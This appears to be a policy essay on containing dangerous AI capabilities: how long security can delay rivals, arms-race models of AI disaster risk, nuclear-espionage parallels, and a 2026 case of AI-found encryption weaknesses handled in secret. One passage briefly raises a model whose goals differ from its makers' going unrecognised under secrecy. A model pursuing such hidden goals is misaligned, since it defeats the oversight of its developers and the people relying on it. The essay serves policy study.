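The lower figure for a well-funded rival comes from the gap between o1 and R1. The upper figure allows for the months a leader uses a model privately and the time distillation may have saved DeepSeek. Because containment ends once a rival gets the capability by any route, even perfect security would probably not keep it from a well-funded rival for more than about 18 months.

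## What a limited period of containment is good for

A company that expects a well-funded rival to match its most dangerous AI model within about 18 months could try to extend that lead, which is easier if only a few well-guarded companies or governments hold such models. Critics of this policy reply that a single theft would defeat it. They would instead use the time to strengthen hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers get the capability.

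A government can do some of both, but the policies interfere with each other. Defenders often need to use a dangerous model, or at least learn what it can do, and each additional person with access might leak it. Anthropic compromised by offering Mythos 5 only to invited organisations.

### The case for stronger guarding

Even a short delay can be valuable. Holloway thinks the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union two or three years, and without them the Korean War might have started later or not at all. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that a small gain in speed matters a great deal if the technology is important enough. By the same reasoning, keeping a dangerous model from a hostile state for two years could be worth a lot of money and inconvenience.

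Containment is more likely to last when the model has few holders. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of having the model stolen in any year, and that the thefts are independent. A single holder would have an 81 per cent chance of avoiding theft for two years, but the chance that five holders would all avoid it is 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real advantage may be smaller because every thief would target the single holder. Having few holders also does not stop an outsider from building the capability independently.

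Security good enough to stop a state seems possible but expensive, and by RAND's estimate a company that started work in 2024 might not have it until about 2029.

Chip controls could also remain effective after a model is stolen, because a thief with few chips can make little use of it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that restrictions on information and materials may reinforce each other, since a stolen design helped the Soviet Union get around the uranium monopoly.

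The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* warns that such controls are burdensome. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Advanced chips are hard to make too, but manufacturers sell them in large numbers for harmless purposes.

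The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give a more general reason for secrecy, which they call the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning researchers make the same dangerous discovery and each decides alone whether to publish, it becomes public even if only the most optimistic of them chooses to publish. They recommend that each researcher defer to what the group would choose, which in such a case usually means staying silent. They add that other considerations can outweigh this one.

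### What guarding costs

Strict security slows research and leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Developers only partly understand how their models reach results, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could make it harder to recognise a model whose goals differ from its makers'. The essay suggests that secrecy did similar damage in the early Cold War, when the United States built a large arsenal of hydrogen bombs without seriously studying the catastrophe that using them would cause.

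Employers lose talent when they vet applicants, and careful employers lose the most. A less careful competitor may hire the risky applicants that a developer turns away.

Secrecy also tends to last longer than the reason for it. In a passage the essay quotes, Wellerstein writes that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". They divide a field into insiders and outsiders and bring suspicion on the people who work in it. He would consider keeping a discovery secret if others are unlikely to make it themselves, it is much more useful for harm than for good, and somebody can control it. Most AI capabilities fail at least the first test, since rivals keep developing them independently.

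### Theft in models of an arms race

Spying may also affect how carefully the competitors work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which mathematically models teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its system causes no disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

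Take two teams that know each other's abilities. If the leader is too careful, the other team will prefer to cut corners and win. The most safety the leader can afford works out as its lead divided by the enmity, so as long as the lead is smaller than the enmity,

*chance of disaster = 1 − (lead ÷ enmity)*

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. A theft that halves the lead raises that chance to 70 per cent. If the theft also angers the victim and raises enmity to 0.6, the chance is 75 per cent. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change is meaningful.

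Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk rises when teams know more about one another's progress. Spying narrows the lead, increases enmity and spreads knowledge, all of which raise the risk in their model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that people who worry about AI disasters may have reason to oppose spying even if they don't care which side wins.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model. They agree that enmity always raises the risk, but they found that a close race is sometimes safer than a very uneven one. A team that is far behind and hates the leader may see skipping safety as its only chance of winning. If it were closer, it could hope to win without taking that risk, so a theft that helped it catch up might make a disaster less likely. The essay concludes, without calculating it, that the extra enmity would outweigh this benefit.

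A commenter on the essay pointed out a problem with relying on a long lead. A team that knows nothing about its rivals may assume they are level with it, even when it is ahead, and do as little safety work as it can. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, that ignorance makes teams more careful. The commenter also objected that such models leave out what a frightened government might do instead of racing, such as sabotage or war. That is a serious omission, and the models are weak evidence about how close a race should be, though their agreement about enmity is more useful.

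### Nunn May and international control

The discovery of Alan Nunn May's spying may have made cooperation harder. Igor Gouzenko's documents revealed it to the Canadian, British and American governments in September 1945, but the public heard about the spy ring only in February 1946. Police arrested Nunn May in early March, the same month that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international control of nuclear material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, citing work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, argues that the discovery may have made countries less likely to hand control of the bomb to an international body.

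The timing was bad, because the plan asked Americans to trust a government that had just been caught stealing from the project, but the plan had larger problems. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. Soviet diplomats objected to the inspections and to losing their veto over punishments, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The alarm over Nunn May, a British scientist, probably made more difference in Washington, where Congress was still debating the Atomic Energy Act and its secrecy rules. The law it passed that summer shut out Britain.

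### Using the time to prepare

Supporters of spreading defences expect dangerous capabilities to get out whatever anyone does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that controlling who develops and receives AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also pursuing adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

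Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, goes further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the technology from spreading, which others think governments must do because AI may make terrible attacks easy and enough people would carry them out.

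A buffer usually lasts longer than containment, because a criminal group with little compute may need years longer than a well-funded rival to match a leading model. A hospital that mainly fears criminals would have more time than an intelligence agency that fears China. But if a Chinese company caught up and published its model's weights, the hospital would lose most of its extra time.

For hacking, the period of containment already looks short. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expect the abilities of models such as Fable 5 to be broadly available within a year, even though AI companies are trying to restrict them. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies cited no secret evidence for this. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter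 that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They were especially worried about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and so benefit from such warnings, but the Five Eyes, which have less of a commercial motive, gave a similar estimate.

During this defender's window, the people who repair flaws can find them with the same AI that attackers could use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, launched a movement called defensive accelerationism in 2023 to speed up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) similarly proposes AI models that learn what normal activity looks like on a network and contain anything suspicious. Developers could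 train them on examples of attacks, including phishing emails, card fraud and designs for malicious DNA.

### Harms that have no good defence

Preparation does little against some harms. In 80 years nobody has built a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Governments have relied on the threat of retaliation, which doesn't deter an attacker nobody can identify, and on limiting who can get fissile material. Some biological attacks might be almost as hard to stop. Better ventilation and stocks of masks and vaccines would help, but a new disease could spread faster than factories could make a vaccine for it.

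Preparation works much better against software flaws, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once everyone has fixed it. The right policy therefore depends on the capability. If a defence exists and people can install it in time, a few months of containment may be enough. If there is no defence, containment offers little beyond delay, and expensive security is easier to justify.

Delay helps only if people do something useful with it. Diplomats had four years to negotiate international control of the bomb while the United States was the only country that had it. By the end of that period, the United States had built well over a hundred bombs, but there was still no agreement on international control.

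### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In December 2026 the American government and several AI companies were trying to guard a dangerous discovery about encryption while preparing for its spread. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so NIST, the American standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards since 2024 that use different mathematics.

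VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

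The government made part of this public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

Many people confused these discoveries with research Anthropic published on 30 November, which described a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that research.

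| Question | What the companies and agencies had disclosed by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| When? | In recent months; they are withholding exact dates |
| How? | With unreleased models; they are withholding the methods |
| Which algorithms are weak? | Withheld |
| How weak are they? | Withheld, apart from assurances that there is no immediate threat |
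| Do the weaknesses affect the post-quantum standards? | No |

The agencies' announcements were confusing about how urgent the threat was. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that, on the same day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" and joined the other two agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread" one. A threat can be serious without being immediate, but people who did not know which algorithms were weak could not judge the urgency for themselves. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new standards, and did not name the weak algorithms either.

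Experts filled the gap with guesses, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both of the web's main older cryptographic methods, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers call a method broken long before anyone can exploit it.

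Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Soviet readers of the Smyth Report had drawn a similar inference from a deleted sentence. When a government tells people which algorithms to replace, it also gives attackers an idea of where to look for weaknesses.

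Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded, so the agency probably did not think the whole method had failed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat. His description and the companies' statement are probably the best public guide to how serious the discovery is, although both come from people who want to prevent a panic.

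Secrecy did harm even within that first week. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to silence, so the experts best placed to correct rumours could not do so. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Soghoian also feared that frightened organisations would change their systems too quickly and break them. VandeHei found that the government had quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compared to a secret regulatory regime.

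Still, attacks on encryption are unusually easy to prepare for, because the replacement was ready before the discoveries were made. A bank can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack on its old system works. The companies could therefore warn defenders while keeping the method secret, which would be much harder if every defender needed the details.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order of June 2026 gives the government's most important systems until 2030 or 2031, and the rest until 2035. If a well-funded rival could repeat a discovery made in the summer of 2026 within 18 months, it would have the method by early 2028, before any of the government deadlines. NIST has promised a faster timetable.

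A rival might make the same discoveries without stealing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, so perfect security at one company would not have kept such discoveries from the other. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, or how far apart in time. The NSA is now considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Limits on customers are easier to justify than limits on research, and the companies are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop code-breaking attacks.

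Upgrading encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. The only protection left for those messages is to keep the decryption method from whoever holds the copies until the contents no longer matter.
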